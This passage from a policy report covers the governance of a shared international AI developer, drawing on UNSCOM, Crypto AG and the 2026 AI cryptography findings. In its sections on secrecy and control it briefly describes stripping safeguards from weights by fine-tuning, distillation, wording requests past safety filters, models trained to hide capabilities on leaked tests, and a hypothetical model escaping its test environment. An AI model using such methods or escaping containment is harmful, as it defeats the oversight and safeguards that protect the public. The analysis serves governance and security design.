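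Some Americans refused to take part. Peter Duberg worked at UNESCO, the UN's education and science organization in Paris, on a contract that ended in December 1954. He declined to answer two American questionnaires and then refused to appear before the board. In July 1954 UNESCO's Director-General, Luther Evans, who was also American, announced that he would renew the contracts of employees like Duberg if they met the required standards of efficiency, competence and integrity. The next month he told Duberg that refusing to appear was inconsistent with the integrity standard. UNESCO's internal appeals board disagreed, but Evans did not change his mind.

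Duberg took his case to the tribunal of the International Labour Organization, which also hears staff disputes from other organizations. In *Duberg v. UNESCO* (1955), the judges ruled that a director-general who helps carry out one member's policy misuses powers that he holds for international purposes. UNESCO had to renew Duberg's contract or compensate him. Two colleagues, Leff and Wilcox, won on the same day in April, and a third, Bernstein, won in October.

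Other members were slow to defend the staff. When a British MP asked in November 1955 whether Britain would seek Evans's resignation, the education minister answered "No", according to Hansard (1955). UNESCO's Executive Board challenged the rulings at the World Court. Only the organization could do this, so the employees could not have appealed there if they had lost. The Court held no oral hearings because the employees could not have taken part on equal terms, and it received their written arguments through UNESCO.

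The International Court of Justice left the rulings in place in *Judgments of the Administrative Tribunal of the ILO* (1956), holding by ten votes to three that the tribunal had been entitled to hear the cases. By nine votes to four, it declined to consider how a director-general should respond to a member's policy, because this type of appeal covered only jurisdiction and serious procedural faults. The tribunal's principle therefore stood, but the Court had not endorsed it.

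The rulings also had little effect in Washington, because they bound UNESCO and left the United States free to keep investigating. American courts ended the program three decades later. David Ozonoff, a doctor, went through the check in 1970 before a six-month job at the World Health Organization (WHO) and was cleared after several months. When he applied again, the WHO would not proceed until he had gone through another check. The WHO had an agreement of this kind with the United States and apparently with no other country.

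In *Ozonoff v. Berzak*, Breyer (1984) wrote for a federal appeals court that the order violated the constitutional right to free speech, because investigators could count advocacy of "revolution" or sedition against an applicant. Calling the result advisory did not change this, since an organization was unlikely to hire someone whose own government doubted their loyalty. The ruling covered only people applying to the WHO. *U.S. Loyalty Program for Certain UN Employees Declared Unconstitutional* (Roy, 1986) reports that in April 1986 another federal court, in *Hinton v. Devine*, declared the whole order unconstitutional and barred the government from advising international organizations on any citizen's loyalty. The government then moved to drop its appeal.

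Staff at a shared AI developer could not count on the same protection, partly because the rulings restrain only the United States. Breyer thought the government's interest was weak because Ozonoff wanted to work for a body that fights disease. A government would have a much better argument for checking its nationals at an organization that held hazardous capabilities, though American courts have limited loyalty rules even at defense plants.

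### Information

The Security Council created the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) in 1991 to rid Iraq of its chemical and biological weapons and long-range missiles after the Gulf War. UNSCOM answered to the Council and had no members of its own, so it was not a treaty-based organization. But it was a shared body that had to keep secrets, and it relied on governments for most of what it needed.

Charles Duelfer, a State Department official who became UNSCOM's deputy chairman in 1993, described its reliance on the United States to Sutterlin (2000), in *Interview with Charles Duelfer*. The first staff did not have maps of Iraq. The United States supplied maps, briefings and flights by U-2 spy planes, which cost it about $7 million a year and which UNSCOM never paid for. From the start, everyone understood that the deputy would be an American. In 1997 Russia proposed, unsuccessfully, that each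 of the Security Council's five permanent members should have a deputy.

A supplier of intelligence can also limit how an organization uses it. American officials sometimes showed satellite pictures to UNSCOM but did not let it keep them. U-2 photographs stayed in New York, except for some used to train teams in Bahrain, and inspectors could not take them into Iraq. France, which later supplied pictures from its own aircraft, set no such limits.

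The United States could also delay an inspection by being slow to help. In the autumn of 1995 UNSCOM was preparing its first inspection of how Iraq hid its weapons. Washington had not delivered the support it promised, so UNSCOM canceled the inspection to send Washington a message. Duelfer said the cancellation had some effect, and the inspection went ahead in March 1996.

UNSCOM tried to become less dependent by finding other suppliers. Scott Ritter, a former US Marine intelligence officer who planned many of its inspections, took U-2 film to Israel for analysis, with American permission. In Frontline's *What UNSCOM Achieved*, Ritter said Israeli help gave UNSCOM an independence that some American intelligence officials found threatening, and that the FBI later investigated him for espionage. He also accused Richard Butler, UNSCOM's chairman from 1997, of letting Washington call off inspections.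 Butler told Scoblic (1999), in *The Lessons and Legacy of UNSCOM*, that Ritter had described conversations that never happened. Butler also said he had reduced UNSCOM's use of governments' intelligence in 1998 to protect its reputation.

Intelligence also went from UNSCOM to governments. UNSCOM borrowed many of its experts from governments, and their contracts forbade them to share its information without permission. When Sutterlin asked how much they took home anyway, Duelfer answered, "Frankly, a lot." Butler knew of staff from several countries who leaked reports to their governments, and he stressed that he was not talking about Americans. By these accounts, the United States was not the only country to take advantage of UNSCOM, though few other governments could have made as much use of what they learned.

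The most serious dispute about information concerned an interception that UNSCOM had asked for. Iraq's security services moved and guarded the hidden weapons, so UNSCOM wanted to know what they were saying. The United States installed equipment in Iraq to pick up their coded radio messages. Arms Control Today's *UN Creates New Panel to Review Iraqi Disarmament* reports that the United States gave Butler and Duelfer the parts relevant to disarmament and kept the rest. In January 1999, newspapers reported that the information had helped the United States choose targets when it bombed Iraq the month before.

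American officials defended the interception by arguing that UN resolutions called on governments to help UNSCOM with intelligence, and that Iraq had given the same security services the job of protecting both the weapons and Saddam Hussein. Duelfer added that listening to a radio signal was no different in principle from photographing a truck, which the Council had accepted. These are fair arguments for intercepting the messages, but they do not justify letting one government decide which messages were relevant, because UNSCOM could not check whether it had received everything it needed or what Washington was doing with the rest.

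### Equipment

UNSCOM also used video cameras to watch Iraqi factories. In 1996 it began sending their pictures by radio to its Baghdad office, using equipment that American technicians installed and operated. In March 1999 the Washington Post reported that the technicians had hidden antennas in the equipment to pick up microwave messages between Iraqi commanders and their troops. Springer's *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime* explained that this differed from the earlier interception because UNSCOM reportedly did not know about it and the messages had nothing to do with UNSCOM's task of finding banned weapons.

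The White House did not confirm or deny that it had kept UNSCOM uninformed. Its spokesman, quoted in CBS News' *Did US Inspectors Spy On Iraq?*, said that everything the United States did was meant to support UNSCOM, and that nobody had used intelligence gathered for UNSCOM to try to overthrow the Iraqi government. Butler, his predecessor Rolf Ekéus and UN Secretary-General Kofi Annan all said they had known nothing of such an operation. The Post's account is well sourced, but it relies largely on unnamed officials, and the government never admitted it. Butler thought it credible that someone had added an extra circuit to the equipment, but said he had no way of knowing.

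Ritter's account suggests how such an operation could stay hidden from the people in charge. He noticed activity that looked to him like American spying under UNSCOM's cover, and he doubted that Ekéus, UNSCOM's chairman, had approved it. He says he took his concerns to Duelfer, who advised him to "stop digging" or risk trouble with the FBI. Ritter wrote a short memo and took the matter no further. He later conceded that he perhaps should have told Ekéus, but explained, "I'm American, above all else." If his account is right, neither he nor Duelfer told Ekéus, although both worked for the UN.

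Ritter also said that nine CIA paramilitary officers had joined an inspection in June 1996, while the United States was backing a plot against Saddam Hussein. The inspectors were trying to enter sites belonging to the guard units that the plotters hoped to use. Ritter had no direct evidence that the officers took part in the plot. They may have done only the logistics and communications work that UNSCOM needed, but Iraq had good reason to suspect otherwise.

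The revelations badly damaged UNSCOM and strengthened its opponents' case. Butler announced in February 1999 that he would not seek another term, Russia called for UNSCOM's abolition, and the inspectors never went back to Iraq. But the reports were not the only cause of the breakdown. Iraq had stopped inspections in August 1998 and monitoring in October, before any of the reports appeared, and the Council was already divided.

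Equipment can give a government access even without its technicians on the premises. Crypto AG, a Swiss company, sold cipher machines to more than 120 countries. In February 2020 the Washington Post and the broadcasters ZDF and SRF used internal intelligence histories to reveal that the CIA and West Germany's foreign intelligence service had secretly bought the company in 1970. The two agencies arranged for many of its machines to use ciphers they could break. Its customers included Iran, but also the United Nations and the NATO members Italy, Spain, Greece and Turkey.

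A buyer would find such a weakness hard to notice because the machine would still scramble messages, and another machine with the same settings would still restore them. In an invented example, a cipher might seem to have 2⁸⁰ possible settings, which would take a computer testing a billion a second about 38 million years to try. If someone who knew the design could narrow these to 2⁴⁰, the same computer would need about 18 minutes.

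In 1977 Peter Frutiger, an engineer at Crypto AG, apparently fixed the weaknesses in Syria's machines without permission. The company fired him after American codebreakers complained that they could no longer read Syrian diplomatic messages. The German service sold its share of the company in 1993, but the CIA stayed involved until 2018.

Crypto AG was a private company outside any treaty organization, so its case concerns suppliers rather than members. It still weakens the common assumption that buying from a neutral country avoids the problem. Many customers had trusted Crypto AG because it was Swiss, but a Swiss parliamentary inquiry found in 2020 that Switzerland's intelligence service had known since 1993 that foreign agencies controlled the company.

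UNSCOM had even less choice of suppliers. The United States provided a secure telephone line between UNSCOM and the State Department, and UNSCOM later received commercial encryption devices for calls between New York, Baghdad and Bahrain. Duelfer thought the devices would make these calls hard for Iraq to intercept, but they offered much less assurance against interception by the United States, which supplied most of UNSCOM's equipment.

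### Territory

A host state may promise never to enter an organization's buildings, but it still controls almost everything around them. Staff need visas, homes and schools, and many are citizens of the host. The buildings need electricity, water and telephone lines. Some organizations also rely on the host's police to protect them.

The United States promised in its 1947 agreement with the UN that its officials would not enter the New York headquarters without the Secretary-General's consent. In early 1953, Secretary-General Trygve Lie gave that consent, allowing FBI agents to work inside the building to question and fingerprint American staff. His successor, Dag Hammarskjöld, made them leave later that year.

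Control of the border gives a host country more power over a shared body. In 1988 the United States refused a visa to Yasser Arafat, the leader of the Palestine Liberation Organization, who wanted to address the UN General Assembly. The US government argued that it had reserved the right to protect its own security. The Assembly moved that part of its session to Geneva, but a laboratory would be much harder to move.

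The 1947 agreement also requires the United States, if electricity or water supplies fail, to treat the UN's needs as equal in importance to those of its own essential agencies. This helps in an ordinary shortage, but the same government decides what counts as essential and restores the supply. CERN depends heavily on French electricity, and in 2022 it voluntarily stopped its accelerators two weeks early to reduce the strain on the grid. An unfriendly host could more easily pressure a shared AI developer, whose computers would need power all year.

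Few treaty organizations would face a host as hostile as Iraq, a defeated state that had accepted UNSCOM under compulsion. Iraq provided the Baghdad building that housed UNSCOM's monitoring center, and some of the staff there were Iraqis. Iraqi officials accompanied inspectors everywhere. Duelfer recalled that when a new inspector got lost on the way to a secret destination, his Iraqi escort could tell him where to go. Encrypted telephones were of limited use because they could not stop anyone from listening in the rooms at either end.

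Iraq also recruited some of UNSCOM's staff. When Hussein Kamal, who had run many of the weapons programs, defected to Jordan in 1995, Ekéus brought a translator to interview him. When Kamal learned that the man was Syrian, he demanded that he leave the room, explaining that Iraq had been paying a Syrian translator at UNSCOM. Duelfer was not sure that it was the same man, but he later confirmed that Iraq was paying a different person on the UN payroll. In October 1997 Iraq tried to choose the inspectors more directly by barring Americans, and Butler withdrew his teams.

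A host can also protect an organization from other members. In April 2018, Dutch military intelligence caught four Russian officers in The Hague with equipment for breaking into wireless networks. They had parked beside the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, a treaty body to which Russia belongs. The organization's own guards would have struggled to find them. To catch such people, a host's service has to watch the streets and radio signals around the building, which also helps it learn what is happening inside.

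### What independence costs

After UNSCOM, the Security Council tried to make inspections less dependent on any one government. In March 1999, a UN panel recommended that inspectors should be UN employees wherever possible. That December, the Council created UNMOVIC, whose staff would be international civil servants barred from taking instructions from governments. Its chairman, Hans Blix, insisted that governments should supply intelligence to UNMOVIC and get nothing in return. He had a single senior official receive the intelligence.

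In *Weaknesses of UNMOVIC*, a slide written about three years after the inspectors left Iraq, the U.S. Department of Defense complained that the new body was "structured to reduce" American influence and had only one American among its top leaders. The department conceded that this would make UNMOVIC more acceptable to other countries, but predicted that it would also make the body less effective. It added that the smaller American presence might discourage Washington from sharing sensitive intelligence with an "untrustworthy organization".

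The warning was partly self-interested, since a government that wants influence has good reason to say that its help depends on getting it. But it was probably also sincere, because American officials would hesitate to give UNMOVIC secrets if they could not see how it handled them.

The inspections that followed are a poor test of the prediction. UNMOVIC entered Iraq in November 2002, and governments did suggest places to search. Blix later said that inspectors had found anything at only three of those sites, and no banned weapons at any of them. After the 2003 invasion, an American-led search that Duelfer later directed found no stockpiles, so the United States probably had little good intelligence to withhold.

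Permanent employment also has a drawback that the panel did not solve. Duelfer argued that a borrowed expert who leaks is easier to deal with, because a call to his government can get him sent home in two days. A UN employee can appeal, and the UN can hardly prove its case if the evidence is the word of a secret defector. The protections that helped Duberg against an unfair dismissal could also help someone in the pay of a security service. They are still worth having, but an organization with dangerous secrets would need a way to take suspected staff off sensitive work before it had proof.

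UNSCOM's experience suggests that a shared body needs help most at the start. Duelfer thought that by 1995 UNSCOM knew more about Iraq's weapons than any government did, although it still needed American aircraft and technical support. But its basic arrangements dated from the years when it knew almost nothing and could hardly refuse an offer of help. The founders of a shared AI developer would face the same difficulty if one member had most of the computers, the most experienced engineers and the best security service. That member would be the hardest to do without and the best placed to take control, and the others would need it most while they were negotiating the rules with it.

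## What would a shared AI developer need to keep secret, and what could it publish?

A shared AI developer could not guard everything it produced, and its members would get little for their money if it tried. The founders would have to decide what to guard, starting with the models themselves. Officials designed the usual rules for classified information around documents, and models differ from documents in ways that affect almost every later choice.

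### How a model differs from a secret document

A copy of a model's weights contains everything the model can do, including things its developer trained it to refuse. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel explain in *Beyond the Binary* (2025) that anyone with the weights can cheaply remove the safeguards by fine-tuning the model (training it a little further on new examples). Fine-tuning can also weaken the safeguards by accident, and standard tests often miss the change. A developer cannot recall weights after releasing them, and license terms are hard to enforce. Meta prohibited military use of its published models, but people allegedly used them for Chinese military purposes.

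The developer has to control who may use a model, and for what, as well as who may copy it. A classified report does no harm while it sits in a safe, but a model is useful only when people run it, and every answer lets the user benefit from its abilities. For example, someone can use the model to learn of a flaw in a hospital's software without seeing the weights.

In April 2026 Anthropic limited access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find and exploit software flaws on its own, according to the company's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses*. Through a program called Project Glasswing, Anthropic withheld the model from the public and gave it to selected organizations so that they could secure their software first. In June the research group Epoch AI concluded that the model was about seven months ahead of the trend in exploiting flaws, though its practical advantage in finding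 them was less clear. On June 9 Anthropic released a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, for general use, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. The selected organizations had a head start of about two months.

Anthropic could choose whichever organizations it thought mattered most, but a treaty organization would have to explain to a small member state why another country's banks could start their repairs two months before its own could. The US government may see models before any customer does. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several.

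Rivals can also learn from a model's answers. In distillation, a developer sends many questions to a stronger model and trains its own model to imitate the answers. Suppose a rival opened many accounts with the shared developer, sent its model 200,000 programming problems, and trained on the answers that worked. The rival would not have the weights or an exact copy of the model, but it might acquire much of the model's skill for far less than the original research cost.

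In September 2026 three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale, according to The Next Web. Reuters later reported that Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique. One American official told Reuters that distillation was the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap with American ones, while two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Either way, a developer that sells access to a model with a hazardous skill should expect rivals to acquire some of that skill.

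Secrecy may also delay the spread of AI capabilities only briefly. Özcan and colleagues cite a 2024 Epoch AI estimate that open-weight models, which anyone can download, were 5 to 22 months behind the best closed ones, depending on the task. In December 2026 the best open-weight models, which were Chinese, were still some months behind. One of the strongest was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. Moonshot had removed cyberattack material from the model's training data, which cut its score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 percent, according to The Next Web. Since its predecessor had scored 33 percent, more than four fifths of the improvement remained. This result suggests that general programming skill can make up for much of what the developer leaves out, though removing dangerous material before publishing a model is still worth doing.

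### What to guard and what to release

The newest model weights would need the strongest protection. Publishing them would let universities, small companies and poorer states run and adapt the model without anyone's permission, but it would let attackers do so too. The argument for keeping an older model's weights secret weakens once freely available models can do what it does, so the organization could publish those weights. Splitting the newest weights among members might protect the weights from any one government, but it would not affect what the organization could safely publish.

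Training methods are harder to keep secret because they are often short. An engineer can remember an idea that cuts training costs by a third, and a competitor can hire her. Such an idea mostly helps other developers, so the reason to keep it secret is commercial, but a method for making a model better at attacking power grids is dangerous no matter who has it. The treaty should have separate rules for commercial secrets and dangerous methods, or members will be tempted to protect ordinary business secrets in the name of safety.

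A test for a dangerous capability includes a set of questions, the model's answers and a score. The answers may contain working attacks. A developer that obtained the questions could train a model to do well on them or to hide what it can do, which would make the test useless. The score is much safer to publish, and governments and companies need it to prepare. Publishing it still carries some risk, because a rival that learns a task is possible may spend more on attempting it.

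If the organization finds a flaw in widely used software, the software's maker needs the details at once, but everyone else is safer if the details stay secret until users have had time to install a fix. A member's intelligence service might prefer that the flaw never be fixed. The US government uses its Vulnerabilities Equities Process to weigh secrecy against safety when it knows of a flaw. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, argues that the process does not weigh them evenly. A fixed deadline for telling the maker, which no member could extend alone, would leave less room for uneven weighing.

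Safety research should nearly always be public, because other developers could use it to make their own models safer and outside researchers could correct it. The main exception is a paper that explains how to defeat safeguards still in use. The organization could publish the finding and hold back the working method until developers have fixed the problem.

A shared developer would have even less reason to hide the rules its model is trained to follow. Publishing them would help citizens and smaller members notice if the model treated one country's companies or politicians more favorably than another's. Keeping them secret would mostly benefit whoever wanted that favorable treatment. The developer would have reason to keep secret the exact filters that detect requests for help with a weapon, since someone who knew them could word a request to get past them.

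Incident reports raise a similar problem. If a model got out of its test environment, other developers would need to know how it happened, but an attacker could exploit the same weakness until engineers fixed it. The organization and its members would also be tempted to keep an embarrassing incident secret by claiming that disclosure would be dangerous. Publishing a short notice quickly would at least make it harder to pretend nothing had happened.

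If a shared developer published figures on computer use, parliaments could see where their money went, and members could see whether one of them was using more than its share. But detailed figures can also give away secrets. VandeHei reports that American companies told the government they had not broken encryption but could plausibly do so with enough computing power. If an organization in that position published that it had moved a third of its computers to one mathematics project, a rival could guess that it was trying to break encryption.

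Council decisions should be the easiest to publish, because citizens can judge a vote to restrict a model without knowing the details of the attacks it could carry out. A member's wish to avoid criticism at home is a poor reason to keep its vote secret.

The periods below are rough judgments, and most would shorten if rivals caught up faster.

| Item | How long secrecy could last | What the organization could publish meanwhile |
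|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Until freely available models can do the same | Purpose, safeguards and test scores |
| Training methods | Months, or a few years for methods that rivals do not find | The general approach |
| Dangerous-capability tests | Weeks for scores; years for questions and working attacks | What the testers looked for, in broad terms |
| Undisclosed software flaws | Until users can install a repair, up to a fixed deadline | The number found and repaired |
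| Safety research | Usually no time at all | The full paper, without any working attack |
| Rules for the model | No time at all, except for exact filters | The full text |
| Incident reports | Until engineers fix the cause | A short notice within days |
| Computer use | A few months for detailed figures | Totals for broad purposes |
| Council decisions | No time for votes; longer for technical annexes | The decision and the reasons for it |

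### The cryptography findings of 2026

Two sets of AI discoveries about encryption became news in the same week, and many people confused them. On November 30, 2026, Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography, which relies on problems about regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions and is meant to resist quantum computers. One paper described an attack on structured lattices, whose repeating patterns make encryption more efficient but give attackers something to exploit. The other three supported the security of some lattice systems.

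Anthropic had shown the results to several outside cryptographers on November 16. Their verdict, in the Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), was reassuring for current users. The assessment explained that the attack mattered mainly because of how the number of steps it needs grows. If *n* is the size of each structured component and the number of components is fixed, the number of steps grows roughly as *n* to the power of log *n*. In a simplified comparison, an older attack takes 2ⁿ steps and a newer one takes *n* to the power of log₂ *n*. Raising *n* from 256 to 512 increases the older attack from 2²⁵⁶ to 2⁵¹² steps, but the newer one only from 2⁶⁴ to 2⁸¹. A designer who relied on larger components for safety would therefore gain much less than expected.

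The real attack requires far more computation than these figures suggest. It would take well over 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations against even the smallest versions of the US standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA. Those standards also become stronger by adding components while *n* stays at 256. CIRG expected others to improve the attack soon, but advised organizations to keep adopting the new standards. It also asked AI companies to report which systems had resisted their attacks and how hard they had tried, since failed attacks are useful evidence.

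Publishing these papers was the right choice. In July the cryptographer Matthew Green explained in *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) why AI discoveries of this kind need outside checking. Anyone can run an attack that recovers real keys and see that it works. A subtler improvement may need a formal proof, and even if a computer has checked the proof, experts still have to check that it proves the right theorem. Green also said, as quoted by Willison (2026), that AI was becoming good at code-breaking at an ideal time, because the world was still choosing its new encryption.

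The other discoveries remain unpublished. On December 5, Anthropic (2026) released a joint statement with OpenAI saying that researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models, and had reported them to the US government. These weaknesses are unrelated to the lattice papers and do not affect the new standards.

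On December 2 the NSA and two other US agencies had announced that AI companies had made such discoveries, and that there was no "immediate and widespread threat" to the cryptography concerned. The NSA also told operators of classified and military networks to move faster to newer encryption. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reported that the NSA's guidance listed older methods to remove, including some that websites widely use. The next day NIST, the US standards agency, said it remained confident in its new standards and urged a faster switch to them (NIST, 2026).

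The New York Times then reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research. According to Faisal's (2026) summary, *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*, the agency wanted any further work limited to a small team that coordinated with it. A Reuters article, published in The Jerusalem Post as *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*, added that Google had paused too and that Anthropic's work had been on hold since October. Its two unnamed sources said the NSA was considering security clearances for researchers and a "first look" at important findings. VandeHei reports that some intelligence officials feared China would steal the work. On December 8, however, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026) reported that the agency disputed accounts that it had requested a pause.

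In their joint statement, OpenAI and Anthropic said they had restricted access to the findings and would not publish their methods or exactly when they made the discoveries. They promised to move their own systems to the new encryption in the first half of 2027 and to stop their models from helping with new attacks on widely used cryptography, but they did not announce a pause. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a podcast that the government was right to decide how such research should proceed and who should see it.

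Shafi Goldwasser, an MIT mathematician who won the Turing Award for her work on cryptography, objected to slowing the research. Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, accepts that researchers must disclose dangerous discoveries carefully and allow time for repairs. But she argues that nobody can expect mathematical discoveries to stay inside one country or a few companies, so a pause would leave other countries free to find the same weaknesses. She co-founded a company that sells encryption products, so she has a commercial interest in the field, but her argument does not depend on it.

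Her argument is strong if other laboratories are only months behind. A pause would then barely delay them, and it would deny defenders a chance to test the replacements. She does not fully answer the worry about theft, because a laboratory that finds an attack creates something for a spy to steal. Better security is a more sensible response than not looking for attacks, but it would have to be very good.

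The government's warnings also showed how hard it is to summarize a secret safely, because officials can hardly tell people which methods to replace without hinting at which are weak. Soghoian describes how Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a widely respected cryptography library, inferred from the methods the NSA had flagged that the hidden discovery might be an attack on common 256-bit elliptic curves. Valsorda also inferred that the attack might not need a quantum computer. Nobody in authority has confirmed this.

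### What CERN's and Euratom's rules would have required

If a treaty organization with CERN's duty to publish had made both sets of discoveries, it would have published the lattice papers, much as Anthropic did. It would also have had to publish the other weaknesses, because CERN's treaty has no exception for dangerous results. The treaty sets no deadline, so the organization could have spent some months checking its work and warning software makers first, but it could not have promised to keep the methods secret indefinitely.

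A request from the NSA to pause would not have bound this organization. Its Director-General could not have taken instructions from a government, and research coordinated with a military code-breaking agency would probably have broken the ban on work for military requirements. But its council could have voted to stop studying cryptography, because the duty to publish covers results, not the choice of subject. An organization that has to publish everything it finds therefore has a good reason not to look for weaknesses, even when defenders need to know about them.

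Euratom's rules would have allowed secrecy, but only after the secret had been shared widely. If an organization with 27 members had found the unpublished weaknesses on September 1, its executive would probably have given them a provisional secrecy grade and sent them to all 27 governments at once. Many of those governments have agencies that read other countries' messages. If each holder had a 2 percent annual risk of a leak, the invented figure from the electricity-grid example, the chance of at least one leak in a year would be about 42 percent.

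By December 1 a single member's request could have made the findings Top Secret, and only a unanimous Council could then have released them. The organization could still have issued a general warning to adopt newer encryption, because officials must classify a document by its contents. It would have been harder to justify leaving a list of the affected methods unclassified.

One nervous member could have kept the lattice attack secret even though it threatened no system in use, and CIRG's cryptographers would have needed clearances to assess it. Under the 1958 regulation, as published on EUR-Lex, a document with several parts also takes the grade of its most sensitive part. If the researchers had put all four lattice papers into one report, their evidence that some lattice systems are secure would have become secret along with the attack.

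### The case for tiered openness

These examples favor a system with several levels of access. Özcan and colleagues propose that developers release a model more widely only as they show that it is safe to do so. Juijn, Pataki and colleagues, in *CERN for AI*, recommend a similar approach for a European AI laboratory, with openness where it is responsible and security where it is necessary. Under such a system, the shared developer could publish most of its safety research, let vetted defenders use a restricted model, and share a working attack on encryption with only a few people. Each restriction should have an expiry date, so that anyone who wants to extend it has to justify doing so. Who sets the levels would matter a great deal, but even a well-chosen committee would need options between publishing a result and withholding it, which the officials who handled the H5N1 papers lacked.

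European governments have used a members-only level before. The treaty several of them signed in 1962 to develop space rockets together made the organization's results "freely accessible to Member States" (FCDO, 1964). Such a level would suit a training method that saves money, since every member has paid for it and none could do much harm with it. It would be a poor choice for a method of breaking encryption, which any member could use against the others.

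The main objection to any restricted level is that it will exclude many defenders. In August 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and more than 100 other companies warned that organizations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks (Axios, *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning*, 2026). Hospitals and water treatment plants were among the likely targets, and a small hospital is unlikely to be among the first to get access to a restricted model. Companies and independent experts have made a similar argument about cryptography research, saying that controls on it would harm national security (Geller, *AI encryption research spurs government-industry clash over potential restrictions*, 2026).

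Soghoian adds that, as he understands it, people told about the hidden weaknesses are sworn to secrecy and could lose access to further information if they spoke publicly. That discourages the people best able to correct a misleading official statement from doing so. He also expects a rushed change of encryption to cost much more than a planned one and to take some important systems offline. The price of bitcoin, which depends on cryptography, fell sharply in the days after the December 2 announcement.

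Secrecy can also concentrate power. A government that saw every code-breaking discovery first could read other countries' messages before those countries knew they needed protection. VandeHei compares the NSA's examination of unreleased models to "a secret regulatory regime", although he thinks the government and the companies handled the encryption findings sensibly. In a shared developer, the member whose security service ran the most restricted level would have the same advantage over its partners.

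These objections are much stronger against indefinite secrecy, or a first look for one government, than against a short delay with a fixed end. The organization could reduce the harm by telling civilian cybersecurity agencies in every member state on the same day what to replace, but not how the attack works. Those agencies could pass the advice to hospitals and small firms. Some of it would leak, and attackers would learn where to look. But people like Valsorda, whose code protects many other people's systems, would no longer have to guess what was wrong from a list of methods to remove.

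## Could the AI models be held so that no single member can take them?

Access levels determine who may see or use a model, but they do little to protect the members from one another. A state that copied the newest weights could leave the organization and keep most of what its partners had paid for. Several groups have proposed joint AI developers, and some of their proposals include measures meant to prevent this.

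### The main proposals

The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, wants Europe to build a "CERN for AI". Its first report, by Juijn and colleagues, planned for about 200,000 specialized chips on at most five campuses. *Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025) then proposed running it as a Joint Undertaking, an EU body that governments and companies fund together, because a new treaty organization would take too long to set up.

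Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, uses the same name for something more global in *My recent lecture at Berkeley*. He wants the United States to lead a civilian project that every country could eventually join. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) proposes a partnership for "bridge powers", countries with plenty of AI talent but too few computers to keep up alone. It leaves out both the United States and China.

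The research organization Forethought gives the most specific plan in *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people can. Forethought calls its plan "Intelsat for AGI", after the satellite communications organization that states founded in 1964. It expects many of the plan's details to be wrong, but they are precise enough to test.

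The Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank, published a paper on a joint laboratory in October 2025. According to PYMNTS, a business news site, the paper models the laboratory's governance on Biosafety Level 4 laboratories, where scientists handle the most dangerous germs. That model is sensible for containment but helps less with shared control, because such a laboratory normally answers to one government.

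The other four plans compare as follows:

| | European CERN for AI | Brundage's global version | Bridge-power partnership | Intelsat for AGI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Members | EU and nearby states, Britain, Switzerland and Canada | The US and allies first, then any country | Middle-sized AI powers | Nine founders including the US; others may buy shares |
| Military work | Some defensive security work | Civilian, but perhaps some defensive work | Stronger armed forces are a benefit | No rule for members' armed forces |
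| Publication | Open models at first, less open as they become dangerous | Open about most things except weights | The founders decide | A major vote to release weights; no rule for papers |
| Security | Two tiers | The highest level, before pooling research on capabilities | No plan for who holds the weights | Split encryption, several sites, shutdown switches |
| Voting | Partly by investment; threshold undecided | Undecided | Undecided | By equity, with a second test for major decisions |

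The European plan mainly guards against outsiders and dishonest employees. Juijn and colleagues use a five-level security scale from RAND, an American research institute, and would start their most sensitive work at level three or four. Level four should stop most standard operations by the world's best state hackers, but only level five is meant to stop most of their top-priority operations. Stealing a partner's newest model would surely be a top priority for any intelligence service that tried it. Juijn and colleagues expect the project might need level five later, whereas Brundage wants to reach it first.

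Petropoulos and colleagues would also license the weights of some risky models to approved companies and keep only the most dangerous ones in-house. Each license would create another copy in another building, subject to the laws of the state where the building was. They would suspend or expel a member for passing on technology without permission, but by then the member would already have the technology.

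Brundage suggests that the NSA might regularly test the project's defenses, but admits there is a fine line between such help and "capture by the national security state". The tests would also show the NSA where the defenses were weak.

The bridge-power plan's main advantage here is probably that it leaves out the United States, the country that would be most able to take control. But Abecassis and colleagues concede that their partnership would depend on American chips. No coalition of middle powers could approach its rivals' spending, either. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* puts the expected capital spending of five American technology companies in 2026 at more than $700 billion. Abecassis and colleagues answer that such a coalition could still afford a leading training run in 2028, which might cost about $6.6 billion, and the computers for it, which might cost about $20.6 billion.

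### Who could carry a vote at Intelsat for AGI

The nine founders in Forethought's proposal are the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The first five already share intelligence, and the other four are essential to making advanced chips. The United States would hold 52 percent of the equity and the other eight founders 15 percent between them. Countries that agreed not to train the most advanced models themselves would receive 10 percent. Other states, companies and individuals could buy the remaining 23 percent in stages.

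Only states can vote, and their votes depend on their equity. An ordinary decision needs more than half the votes, so the United States could make it alone. A major decision, such as releasing a model's weights, needs two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founders (six of the nine).

The United States could block a major decision alone, because it would always have more than a third of the votes. Any four of the other founders could also block one, because only five founders would be left to support it. If the eight founders other than the United States held equal shares of 1.875 percent, those four would together hold just 7.5 percent of the equity.

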